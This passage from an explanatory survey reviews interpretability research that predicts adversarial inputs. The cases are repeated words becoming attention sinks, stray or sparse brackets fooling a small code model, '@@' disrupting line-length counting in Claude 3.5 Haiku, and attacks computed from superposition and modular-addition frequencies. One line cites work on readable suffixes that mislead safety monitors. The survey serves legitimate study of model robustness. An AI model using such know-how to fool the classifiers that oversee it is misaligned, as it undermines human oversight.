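Here r is the length of the longest value vector and δ is a constant that depends on the model. The bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. Yona and colleagues prove that this carries through all the layers, so that as a word is repeated more times, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of that word on its own. The last copy is then represented like the first token of a text, and it also becomes an attention sink.

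The theorem requires that information about a token's position affects only the queries and keys, which is true of most current language models. It doesn't give the number of repetitions needed, which in the experiments was about 450 for LLaMA-1, 1,000 for Llama-2, 1,200 for Mistral-7B and 4,000 for Llama-3-8B. Some words did not become sinks in Llama-2 even after many repetitions, and the researchers do not know why.

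So far, this explains a failure that was already known. The researchers also started from the observation that repeated words attract as much attention as first tokens, so their explanation accommodates that observation rather than predicting it.

### Different words that share a head

For many words in Llama-2, the output of a single first-layer attention head is enough to determine whether the model marks the word as a first token. The head varies by word, so the vocabulary falls into groups by head. Yona and colleagues reasoned that a head might treat different words from its group much like copies of one word. If so, a text made of different words from one group should produce extra attention sinks even if no word repeats.

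They tested this by measuring the length of the residual stream vector after the layer that creates the sink. In two examples, each using two different words from the same group, the lengths were 18.4 and 16.5 in one and 19.0 and 14.3 in the other. They say these are far larger than the length for any ordinary token after the first. The first word in each example should have a long vector anyway because it comes first, so the evidence is the lengths for the second words, 16.5 and 14.3.

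This is a good prediction because someone who didn't know about the heads would have no obvious reason to expect it. The words in a group do not need to be related in meaning, and a filter for repeated words would not detect them. Blind search for the pairs would also be slow, because Llama-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens gives roughly a billion ordered pairs. Someone without access to the activations could not measure which pairs create a sink.

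But the published test is small. The researchers do not report testing a pair of words from two different groups, a natural control that should not create a second sink. The examples also appear to consist of just the two words. In an ordinary prompt, earlier text would take up some of the attention, so the same effect might require many words from the same group.

The prediction concerns the model's activations. The researchers did not measure how often groups of such words make the model produce unrelated or memorized text. They explain that it is hard to tell whether a given output comes from the training data, and that the link between attention sinks and memorized text remains unclear. The California prompt is the more complete test in this respect because it changed the model's answer.

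### Repairing the model

Yona and colleagues also used their explanation to repair the model. They copied the activation of one sink neuron at the second token, where it is normally low, to all later positions. This prevents repeated words from becoming sinks while still allowing the first token to become one. In the few examples they show, the repaired model no longer drifts into unrelated text.

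They then tested three repaired models on five standard benchmarks. Llama-2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 percentage points, while Mistral-7B lost 0.48 to 1.11 points. The largest loss was 1.83 points, for LLaMA-1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The researchers call these changes negligible, although Mistral-7B did slightly worse on all five benchmarks. The edit only blocks the neuron that turns a repeated word into a sink, so the word still resembles a first token.

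### Attention sinks in newer models

The general explanation seems to hold beyond Llama-2, though the groups of words may be specific to that model. Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in all four models they studied, but the first attention layer worked this way only in Llama-2. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) confirms that in Llama-3-8B, too, the sink appears with an unusually large vector at the first token.

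Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the role of causal masking by forcing the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. They then counted the heads in which later tokens gave it more than 30 percent of their attention on average. The share of such heads rose from 0.1 to 74 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0 to 51 percent in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4 to 15 percent in a newer version of Mistral-7B. Applying this restriction in only the first three layers had almost the same effect as applying it in all of them.

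They also designed inputs to test their explanation that a sink forms where a token's attention output contains only one kind of value vector. A text made entirely of one repeated token should then have large activations at every position. Inserting one different token near the beginning should preserve the large activations before it but remove those after it, because attention at the later positions now mixes two kinds of vector. This happened in Llama-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-7B. The effect was weaker in Mistral and barely visible in pythia-1b.

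These texts had only 64 tokens, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of repetitions in the earlier study. The formula for the bound explains the difference. If nothing comes before the repeated word, k and the bound are both zero, so even the second copy should look like a first token. Fu and colleagues found the same in Qwen3-4B, where all 15 copies of a repeated token had value vectors about as short as that of a normal first token.

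Fu and colleagues also gave repeated tokens to models that treat positions differently. GPT-2 adds position information directly to each token's starting vector, so two copies of a word never start with the same vector and the theorem does not apply. As one would expect, its first token remained a sink, while in Llama-2 the attention spread over all the copies.

The first token also remained a sink in OpenAI's gpt-oss. In this model, each head has an extra learned number b that takes a share of the attention without copying anything. If each copy of a word has the same attention score s, the output after n copies is

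v · n·e^s / (n·e^s + e^b)

This value grows with n, so the model can still distinguish an early copy from a later one. But the difference shrinks as n grows, so very long repetitions might still be a problem.

Some developers now try to remove attention sinks altogether. The extra number in gpt-oss may not be enough, since *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the model still relies on very large activations at the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when the company MiniMax tried the same method, some heads continued to use the first token as a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more effective change, a learned gate that can reduce a head's output after the attention step. The gate cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), which discusses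 it as part of the model Qwen3.5.

Without sinks, a repeated word should no longer attract attention in the way Yona and colleagues describe. But the theorem does not depend on sinks, and a gate calculated from the token itself would be the same for identical tokens. In gated models, the last of many copies should therefore still resemble a word standing alone, but this resemblance should do less damage. Researchers could test this by giving gated models the same long repetitions.

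## Counting bracket depth and line length, and how the counts go wrong

Gao and colleagues fooled a small Python model with stray brackets in a comment, because the model estimates nesting depth from an average over the text so far. They also predicted that the model would close a very long nested list only once, since each bracket counts for less in a longer text. Researchers at Anthropic studied a more complicated count in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tracks the number of characters in a line to determine where to break it. They disrupted its line breaks by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose.

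### Setting most of the weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from many others. This makes it hard to tell where one circuit ends and another begins. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models.

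A neuron in such a model can read from only a few entries, or channels, of the residual stream and write to only a few. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks like the bracket one, each with two possible answers. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else fixed at its average. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The circuits found this way were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well.

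### From brackets to a decision

The bracket circuit works in three steps.

1. **Detect.** The token for an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream. A head in layer 2 combines them into one signal, which is on at every opening bracket and off at other tokens.
2. **Average.** This head's queries are close to zero and its keys are constant, so every token gets about the same score. The head therefore averages the signal over all the text so far and writes the result to channel 1249.
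3. **Apply a threshold.** A head in layer 4 uses channel 1249 as its query. By default its attention goes to a sink, and it produces an output only if the query is large enough to draw attention away from the sink. That output makes the model close the list with two brackets.

If the text so far has n tokens and m of them are opening brackets, the average is

d = m / n

In the third step, let κ be the strength of a token's key and b the strength of the sink. Compared with the sink alone, the token receives a share of the attention equal to

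e^(κd) / (e^(κd) + e^b)

When κ is large, this share switches from almost zero to almost one around d = b/κ, so the head works like a threshold.

This description leaves out layer 3, where attention also writes to channel 1249 in a pattern that closely follows layer 2. The researchers treated layer 3 as an amplifier. To check this, they replaced its contribution with a fixed multiple of layer 2's, plus a constant, which raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. Layer 3 is therefore mostly, but not completely, redundant here.

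### Two failures that follow from an average

Suppose the threshold is 0.05. This number is only an illustration, but any fixed threshold has similar consequences.

| Text before the end of the list | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted closing brackets | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 32 | 0.031 | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 32 | 0.063 | Two | Two |
| Comment with two stray brackets, then the flat list | 3 | 40 | 0.075 | Two | One |
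| Comment without brackets, then the flat list | 1 | 40 | 0.025 | One | One |
| Nested list with a very long row | 2 | 80 | 0.025 | One | Two |

The stray brackets raise the average. A comment of the same length without brackets lowers it slightly and should do no harm to a flat list. The number of stray brackets also matters, since just one in the eight-token comment would bring the average to exactly 0.05, which is not above the threshold.

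A long list has the opposite effect. With two opening brackets, the average is 2/n, so it falls below 0.05 once the text has more than 40 tokens. The errors should all go in one direction, because a flat list already has a low average and extra length only lowers it. Making one row longer should work better than adding rows, since each new row usually begins with another opening bracket.

The formula also suggests failures that Gao and colleagues do not report testing. A flat list near the start of a file should look nested, because one bracket among fewer than 20 tokens gives an average above 0.05. This effect may be weak in practice because each head in the model, as in gpt-oss, has its own extra learned number b that takes a share of the attention. The average is therefore closer to m / (n + e^b) and changes less in short texts. The circuit as described also has no detector for closing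 brackets, so a finished list earlier in the file should count towards the depth as much as a stray bracket. Finished lists are very common in real code, and if the model handles them correctly, something outside the described circuit must be helping.

### What happened when they tried it

Both predictions came true. On long nested lists, the complete model failed to produce the second bracket, as did the isolated circuit. The errors tracked the activation of channel 1249 as it shrank.

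The result for channel 1249 is important because many models do worse on longer inputs, for various reasons. Someone testing the model from the outside could easily have found the error by trying a long list, but they would have had no reason to expect that flat lists would be unaffected, or that the failure would depend on the share of opening brackets rather than length itself. Varying the share and the length separately would show this most clearly. Gao and colleagues demonstrate the attacks with examples and a graph, but give no success rates in the text.

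The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness is not peculiar to weight-sparse models. It may also mean that dense models average their brackets, but a model could lose track of nesting in a long list for another reason. More generally, sparse and dense models tend to have trouble predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts.

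The mechanisms of sparse and dense models can be compared directly. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and a dense one. They changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type, translated the change, and added it to the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Gao and colleagues did not repeat this test for the bracket circuit, so the only evidence that dense models also use averaging is that they make the same mistake.

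### Could the average be an artifact of pruning?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on short stories and repeated the search for small circuits. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model, but some of these circuits worked differently from the models they came from.

In one task, the model completes phrases such as "when mia was at the park," with "she" or "he". In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and the circuit still works because only names carry a strong signal. The main step in the bracket circuit is also an average, so pruning might have produced it in the same way.

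The long-list attack is good evidence that the full model, and not just the pruned circuit, averages its brackets. Otherwise we would have no particular reason to expect the full model to fail when the list became long, or its failures to track changes in channel 1249.

Drori also tested circuits on prompts unlike those used to find them. The model had to continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so the right pronoun could be found either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 percent of the time. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original prompts. On the same-gender prompts, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun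 almost no probability because they had kept only the rule about the second name. Anyone relying on them would have predicted the wrong behavior, as with the published name-copying circuit.

The search can even find circuits for nonsense rules that the model never learned. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and a circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so circuit size carries some information, but a small circuit with high accuracy is not enough to show how the model works. Drori set the deleted activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks averages may give more faithful circuits, but in these models they also gave much larger ones, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

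### How far the approach extends

Gao and colleagues explained circuits by hand for three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day. Even the bracket circuit is not cleanly separate from the rest of the model. Its six channels have 283 connections to other parts, and the components the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They say this circuit would probably be hard to trace without examples of the task.

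Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, because graphics chips are designed to multiply full matrices. The researchers could not scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They do not expect to train a leading model this way, and suggest building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 or using a sparse model to study a dense one on a single important task, such as deception.

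Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later studied the same Python model in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, where they tried to explain single weights without starting from a task. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where in the text the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python rule describing those places. They then tested each rule on new text. If the rule is right, deleting the weight only where the rule applies should do nearly as much harm as deleting it everywhere, and deleting it only elsewhere should do little.

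The rules for 15 percent of the sampled nonzero weights held up reliably across ten new sets of text, compared with only 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, a dense model. The new text came from the same kind of source as the old, so this is a weaker test than an input designed to be unusual. But since each rule is a program, someone could use it to write code that should make a particular weight matter, and similar code in which that weight should not matter.

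In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. They found circuits with a median of 12 neurons, but tested them by changing activations rather than with new inputs.

### How Claude knows where a line ends

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width, so a language model that predicts such text also has to predict the line breaks. This is harder than it sounds because the model receives tokens without their character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

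In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line so far has 42 and ends with "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which takes ten characters including the space before it and the period after it. Eight are left, so the model should start a new line. If the sentence is about tin instead, the word fits and the model should write it on the same line.

The researchers found ten features that track the number of characters since the last newline. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap and get wider as the line gets longer. To see the whole representation, they averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 average vectors lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation between them. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be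 very long to keep neighboring counts apart, and 150 separate directions, which would take up too much of the model's capacity.

An edit confirmed that the model uses this curve. For the last word of the prompt, where the true count is 42, the researchers changed the activation vector x to

x′ = x − μ_42 + μ_c

where μ_c is the average vector for a count of c. They made a matching change to the word before it. By choosing different values of c, they could change whether the model predicted a newline.

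Several attention heads together count the characters in a line. At the beginning of a line, each head puts all its attention on the previous newline, which acts as a kind of attention sink. Each head then shifts its attention to the tokens in the line after a different number of tokens. One head stays on the newline for about four tokens, during which it contributes an estimate of 5 to 20 characters. Once none of its attention is on the newline, its estimate is about 40, adjusted for whether the recent tokens are long or short. Each head's estimate is rough, but the sum of five heads in the first layer accounts for 93 percent of the variation in the true count.

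The model also needs the line width. At each newline, it represents the length of the line that just ended. Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this length with the current count. Their weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count lines up with a width a few characters larger. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the earlier newline when the current line is nearly full. One head alone cannot distinguish some distances, such as 5 and 17 characters from the edge. After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there had to be others, and those they found respond at different distances.

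Finally, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the likely next word, and predicts a newline if the word is too long to fit.

### Two characters that distract the heads

The researchers then wanted to create something like a visual illusion, in which surrounding marks make a line look longer or shorter than it is. They examined how the heads that matter for counting behave in a wider range of text. Some of these heads normally attend from one newline to the previous newline, but in certain files they attended from a newline to the characters "@@" instead.

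These files were diffs, which show the changes between two versions of code. In a diff, "@@" marks the end of some position numbers, and code can follow on the same line. It makes sense to measure the length of that code from "@@" instead of from the last newline. In ordinary prose, the length should still be measured from the newline, so the researchers predicted that adding "@@" there would draw the heads' attention away from the newline and interfere with the line break.

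On the original aluminum prompt, the model gave a newline a probability of 0.79. When "@@" was inserted without changing the length of the lines, a newline was no longer the clear prediction, and the heads split their attention between the previous newline and the inserted characters.

As a comparison, Gurnee and colleagues put 180 two-character strings in the same places. Half were one character repeated, like "@@", but this made no clear difference. Most strings lowered the probability of a newline somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these look like code or separators, such as ">>" and "}}". The strings that disrupted the prediction most also tended to distract the counting heads most. The paper shows this correlation in a graph but doesn't give a coefficient.

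The 180 strings are a better set of controls than those in most of the language-model studies described so far, but they also show that the explanation was not needed to find the attack. Anyone could have run the same strings through the model and noticed that "@@" was one of the most disruptive, though understanding why would have been harder. Strings from code might, for instance, be evidence that the text is no longer wrapped prose, which would make the model less likely to break the line at 50 characters. The correlation with the heads' attention is evidence against this, but it is not decisive, because a string typical of code could affect both the attention and the line break. The researchers do not report restoring the heads' original attention in the altered prompt, as Wang and colleagues did with the suppressor heads in the California prompt.

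A second experiment is more convincing on this point. The researchers showed the model two lines of text and asked which was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one line could make the model wrongly choose that line, whichever order the answers came in. The effect depended on how much text followed the "@@". If that text alone was longer than the other line, the model said the other line was shorter, as one would expect if it starts counting at "@@". For example, the model should judge a 60-character line with 18 characters after the "@@" to be shorter than a 30-character line, but not if 35 characters follow the "@@". A general impression that the text is code would not explain this pattern.

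The prediction for the aluminum prompt was less exact. The researchers expected a disruption but did not calculate which width or count the model would arrive at. It is also unclear whether the model would break the line earlier or later. If the heads measure an earlier line from "@@", the model should underestimate the line width, which could make it break the current line sooner. But the boundary heads respond when the count is slightly below the width. If the model estimated the width as 20, a count of 42 would be far past it, and these heads might not respond at all. Placing "@@" at different distances from the end of the line and reading the width from the activations would show whether this happens.

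### An input from the algorithm and an input from the data

Once Gao and colleagues knew that the model compares an average with a threshold, they could have worked out both bracket attacks on paper by calculating the effects of extra brackets and extra length, including the direction of the errors. If the model had handled long nested lists without errors, they would have had to revise their description of the algorithm.

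Nobody could have derived "@@" from the counting algorithm in this way. The algorithm explains why attending to the wrong token is harmful, but not which tokens attract a head. Gurnee and colleagues learned that from real diffs. Their method is closer to the search for words that attract the suppressor heads in Llama-2, except that they looked at the heads' behavior on actual text rather than a list of word vectors. The prediction was still new, because they had seen the heads attend to "@@" only where this was useful, and they predicted what would happen where it was not.

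A success with "@@" therefore supports a different claim from a success with long lists. It shows that these heads matter for measuring line length, but it would fit many accounts of how they do it, because the prediction doesn't depend on the rotated curves or the different offsets.

Each way of finding inputs misses failures that the other could find. Arithmetic can reveal weaknesses in the algorithm as the researchers describe it, but not side effects of the same parts' other functions. Looking at more data can reveal these side effects, but researchers can't know when they have found them all. Gurnee and colleagues did not predict ">>" or "}}", for example. Better tools may help. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a program for exploring what attention heads do across the full range of a model's data, which should make exceptions like "@@" easier to notice.

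### Line counts in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot check its attention heads. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same ability in models with public weights. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and counted how often each model's top prediction contained a newline where a line should end.

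| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, four sizes | 12.3–19.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% |

The largest GPT-2 has more than three times as many parameters as Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer line breaks, so size alone does not explain these differences. The researchers suspect that the training data matters more.

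The curve also appears in the Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models and in Llama-3.1-8B, where three dimensions capture about 94 to 98 percent of the variation between the average vectors for different counts. GPT-2's representation is much less orderly, as expected from its poor line breaks. The count is easiest to read somewhat later than in Claude, usually in layers 3 to 6 but in one model only in layer 18. These results come only from reading activations, without an edit like the one in Claude.

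T-Tech did not try "@@". Researchers could test the whole explanation in an open model, including the step that Gurnee and colleagues left out, which is restoring the heads' attention. The explanation also predicts that if the heads learned to attend to "@@" from diffs, the string should not disrupt line breaking in a model that can break lines but has seen hardly any diffs.

Delimiters seem to matter for other counts as well. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model read two random strings of equal length, each followed by a delimiter, and then predicted where a third string would end. When the researchers replaced the activations at the first two delimiters with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted the shorter length almost as reliably as if it had read that prompt. The delimiters evidently store the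 target length, much as newlines store line width in Claude. The experiment changed activations rather than the input, but it suggests an input to try. An extra delimiter in the middle of each example string should make the model end the third string too early, while an ordinary character in the same place should not.

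## Adversarial inputs calculated from how features are arranged

Researchers can also calculate adversarial inputs from the directions in which a network stores its features, instead of from an algorithm as in the bracket attacks. If two directions overlap, activating one feature also partly activates the other. Someone who knows the directions can therefore work out which features, activated together, will trigger another that is absent from the input. The igloo collage used a similar overlap within a single neuron.

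### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, so any further features have to overlap with others. Suppose feature i has strength f_i and a direction w_i of length 1. The layer's activation vector is then

h = Σ_i f_i w_i

and the reading on a target feature t is

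w_t · h = f_t + Σ_(i≠t) f_i cos θ_it

where θ_it is the angle between the two directions. The first term is the feature's real strength, and the rest is interference.

For example, five features can share two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each feature then has two neighbors 72 degrees away and two other features 144 degrees away.

| Features active at strength 1 | Reading on the target |
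|---|---|
| The target alone | 1 |
| One neighbor | cos 72° = 0.31 |
| Both neighbors | 2 cos 72° = 0.62 |
| Both distant features | 2 cos 144° = −1.62 |

With both neighbors active, the reading on the target is 0.62 although the target is absent. The two neighbors read only 0.19 each, because they are 144 degrees apart and mostly cancel out. Their sum is the same vector the target would produce alone at strength 0.62, so later layers that receive only this vector respond identically in both cases.

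This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent. If each feature appears independently in 5 percent of inputs, two particular neighbors appear together in only one input in 400. The network can also subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero (a step called a ReLU). That removes the interference from a single neighbor but leaves 0.31 when both neighbors are active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an even tighter case, with two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

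Training makes a network handle common combinations of features, but does little to make it handle rare ones. To trigger a target feature, one could activate together features that overlap with it, even if their meanings are unrelated to its own. Many small overlaps can add up. Forty features that each overlap with the target by 0.1 need a strength of only 0.25 each to produce a reading of 1. As a control, one could activate the same number of features at right angles to the target, which should leave its reading unchanged.

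### Testing whether overlap makes networks easier to fool

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features and then reconstruct them. They found that vulnerability to adversarial examples rose as features became sparser, closely following the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports that Elhage and colleagues used the weights to calculate the best attack on each output feature, then took the most damaging one. They avoided gradient descent because the gradient through an inactive ReLU is zero, so it doesn't show which way to change the input.

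The calculation also explains why the two curves match. Suppose an attacker may change the features by a total length of ε. The reading on the target moves most if each feature changes in proportion to its overlap with the target, and it then moves by

ε · √(Σ_i cos² θ_it)

The sum includes the target. For the pentagon, its square root is √(5/2), or about 1.58, compared with 1 if no features overlap. Whenever features are spread evenly, this factor is the square root of the number of features per dimension.

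Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 30 networks that each represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied how often features were present, from always to a tenth of the time, and attacked the networks with a single gradient step of at most 10 percent of the average input's length. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, and the correlation was about 0.99 for attacks calculated from the weights.

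The gradient attacks showed one exception, a dip in vulnerability where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain this dip, but each feature in such a pair interferes only with its opposite. A ReLU can remove this interference because it is negative.

They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples as well as normal ones, lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the network trained without it.

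Real networks are harder to test because nobody has a complete list of their features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 image classifiers and treated higher reconstruction error as a sign of more superposition. The error was lower for classifiers with stronger adversarial training. In the last stage of the network, a many-step gradient attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet-18 directly, so they do not know how much of its vulnerability is due to superposition.

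The link between adversarial training and superposition may not be general either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training reduces superposition when the task is hard for a network of that size, but can increase the number of features when the task is easy.

### Calculated attacks and searched ones

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compared calculated attacks with a standard gradient search. Their network receives a group of numbers for each class and has to name the group with the largest sum. It first squeezes the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. The best change for turning class j into class k is

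δ ∝ Wᵀ(v_k − v_j)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and v_j and v_k are the directions for the two classes. The formula often changes inputs that belong to neither class, because their directions overlap with the difference between v_j and v_k.

The search found changes that pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored zero. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network is linear up to its final scores. The formula is therefore the gradient of the difference between two scores, and a gradient search should follow it whether or not the features overlap.

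The researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when the network had as many dimensions as classes. In another experiment, they kept two dimensions and increased the number of classes from two to eight, and accuracy under attacks of one fixed size fell from 100 to 56.3 percent.

### A three and a zero that become a five

In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley used overlap between features to design images that a person could draw. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network has 128 neurons that detect features and feed two branches. One branch classifies the digit directly from these features. The other compresses them to two dimensions, reconstructs them, and then classifies the digit with the same final layer. On normal test images,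 the compression lowers accuracy only slightly, from 95.81 to 94.34 percent.

When Wilkinson and Anley plotted the directions of the nearly 40 features in use, the directions for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. An image with features of both 3 and 0 should therefore produce a vector that points towards 5.

They first added together the ideal images for one feature of each digit. The squeezed branch strongly classified the result as a 5, while the direct branch only weakly favoured 3. They then drew a combination of a 3 and a 0 by hand, using only black and white pixels. The drawing activated only three features, one for 0 and two for 3, but after the squeeze the features for 5 became active and the network again classified the image as a 5.

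The direct branch is a good control because it uses the same image and the same feature detectors, so the error must come from the squeeze. But the researchers present only two images, give no success rate, and do not report trying other pairs of digits that should not produce a 5. There are only 45 possible pairs of different digits, so someone could have overlaid them all and found the error without looking inside the network.

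Two dimensions for almost 40 features is extreme, so Wilkinson and Anley checked whether larger models have enough overlap. They measured the angles between about 65,000 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one of Google's Gemma 2 language models. On average, a feature's closest neighbor had an overlap of 0.49 and its 27th closest had 0.25. Any four of those 27 neighbors together would therefore give a reading of at least about 1 for the feature, even when it was absent. But some of the features may overlap because their meanings are related, and it would be no surprise if related features activated each other. Wilkinson and Anley did not attack the model, and they did not know how to make its attention heads bring unrelated features together at one token.

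*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* also uses interpretations of neurons to write readable inputs that mislead safety classifiers.

### Adding numbers as angles

Researchers know far more about networks trained on modular (clock-like) addition. *Attacking the Representation Manifold*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses this knowledge to predict what a successful attack should look like.

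Neel Nanda and others worked out the algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). For addition modulo p, the network turns a number a into an angle, 2πka/p, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It does this at several frequencies k. The larger k is, the further the angle moves when a increases by one. The network then combines the angles for a and b into the angle for their sum, and gives each possible answer c the score

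Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

as *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarizes it. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At k = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. Using a few frequencies together separates the right answer from the others much better. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the one-layer transformers Nanda and others studied used between three and eight frequencies. Because other training settings can lead to a different mechanism, as the paper also notes, an attack has to be based on the particular network.

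### Why an attack should use the same frequencies

The network receives each number as a list of p entries, with a 1 in the position for that number and 0 everywhere else. An attacker makes a small change δ_j to every entry j. At frequency k, this changes the stored cosine by

Σ_j δ_j cos(2πkj/p)

and the stored sine by the matching sum with sines. If δ is a wave at a frequency that the network doesn't use, these sums are zero at every frequency that it does use. Any part of the attack at other frequencies is wasted.

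Waves at the right frequencies are very efficient because their effects add up over all the entries. Stevinson and colleagues built an attack from these waves for addition modulo 113, using a network with about seven frequencies. They calculated the waves without gradients and measured the total length of the smallest change that made the network get 0 + 0 wrong.

| Change to the first number | Length needed |
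|---|---|
| Gradient search | 0.17 |
| Calculated waves | 0.22 |
| A change to one entry | 0.97 |
| Random noise | 2.04 |
| The same amount added to every entry | 6.20 |

Suppose the attack divides a perturbation of length 0.22 equally among seven frequencies. No entry then changes by more than about 0.08, but the network's reading at each frequency can shift by about 0.6, which is large on a circle of radius 1. An attack that changes only one entry must change it by almost 1, the value that marks the number itself.

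The last row is a control. Adding the same amount to every entry is a wave of frequency zero, which should not affect the stored angles, and it had to be 28 times as long as the calculated attack. The calculated attack came close to the gradient search, needing about 1.3 times its length. These figures are for a single sum.

*Attacking the Representation Manifold* comes to the same conclusion. Its gradient attacks concentrated on the frequencies the network uses, and attacks restricted to those frequencies were competitive with unrestricted ones. The study also separates two effects an attack can have on a stored number. It can shift the number's angle, which makes it look like a different number, or change its distance from the center of the circle, which makes that frequency count for more or less.

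If attacks work through particular frequencies, they should transfer only to networks that share those frequencies. In Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, none of the attacks transferred to networks with different frequencies. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* reports that the overlap between two networks' frequencies predicts how well attacks transfer.

The mechanism also implies that adversarial training should make the network use more frequencies, so an attacker would have to divide the same budget among more of them. With all 56 possible frequencies in use instead of seven, a total length of 0.22 would shift each reading by only about 0.2. The workshop study makes the same prediction and connects it to a trade-off, since extra frequencies use more of the network's capacity.

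Stevinson and colleagues tried a different defense, certified training, which aims to guarantee correct answers for all changes up to a given size. When each entry could change by at most 0.005, accuracy under attack rose from 0 to 85 percent. Larger attacks still succeeded and continued to use the network's frequencies.

These are good predictions because they specify the shape of the attack, which networks it transfers to, and which changes should do almost nothing. Someone without access to the weights could find the frequencies that matter by trying waves at all 56, but would have little reason to think of waves. The inputs are artificial, though, because nobody can type a number that is mostly 0 and also a few percent 17, whereas a user can test a digit-addition network by asking for 445 + 555.

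### Overlapping features or fragile patterns?

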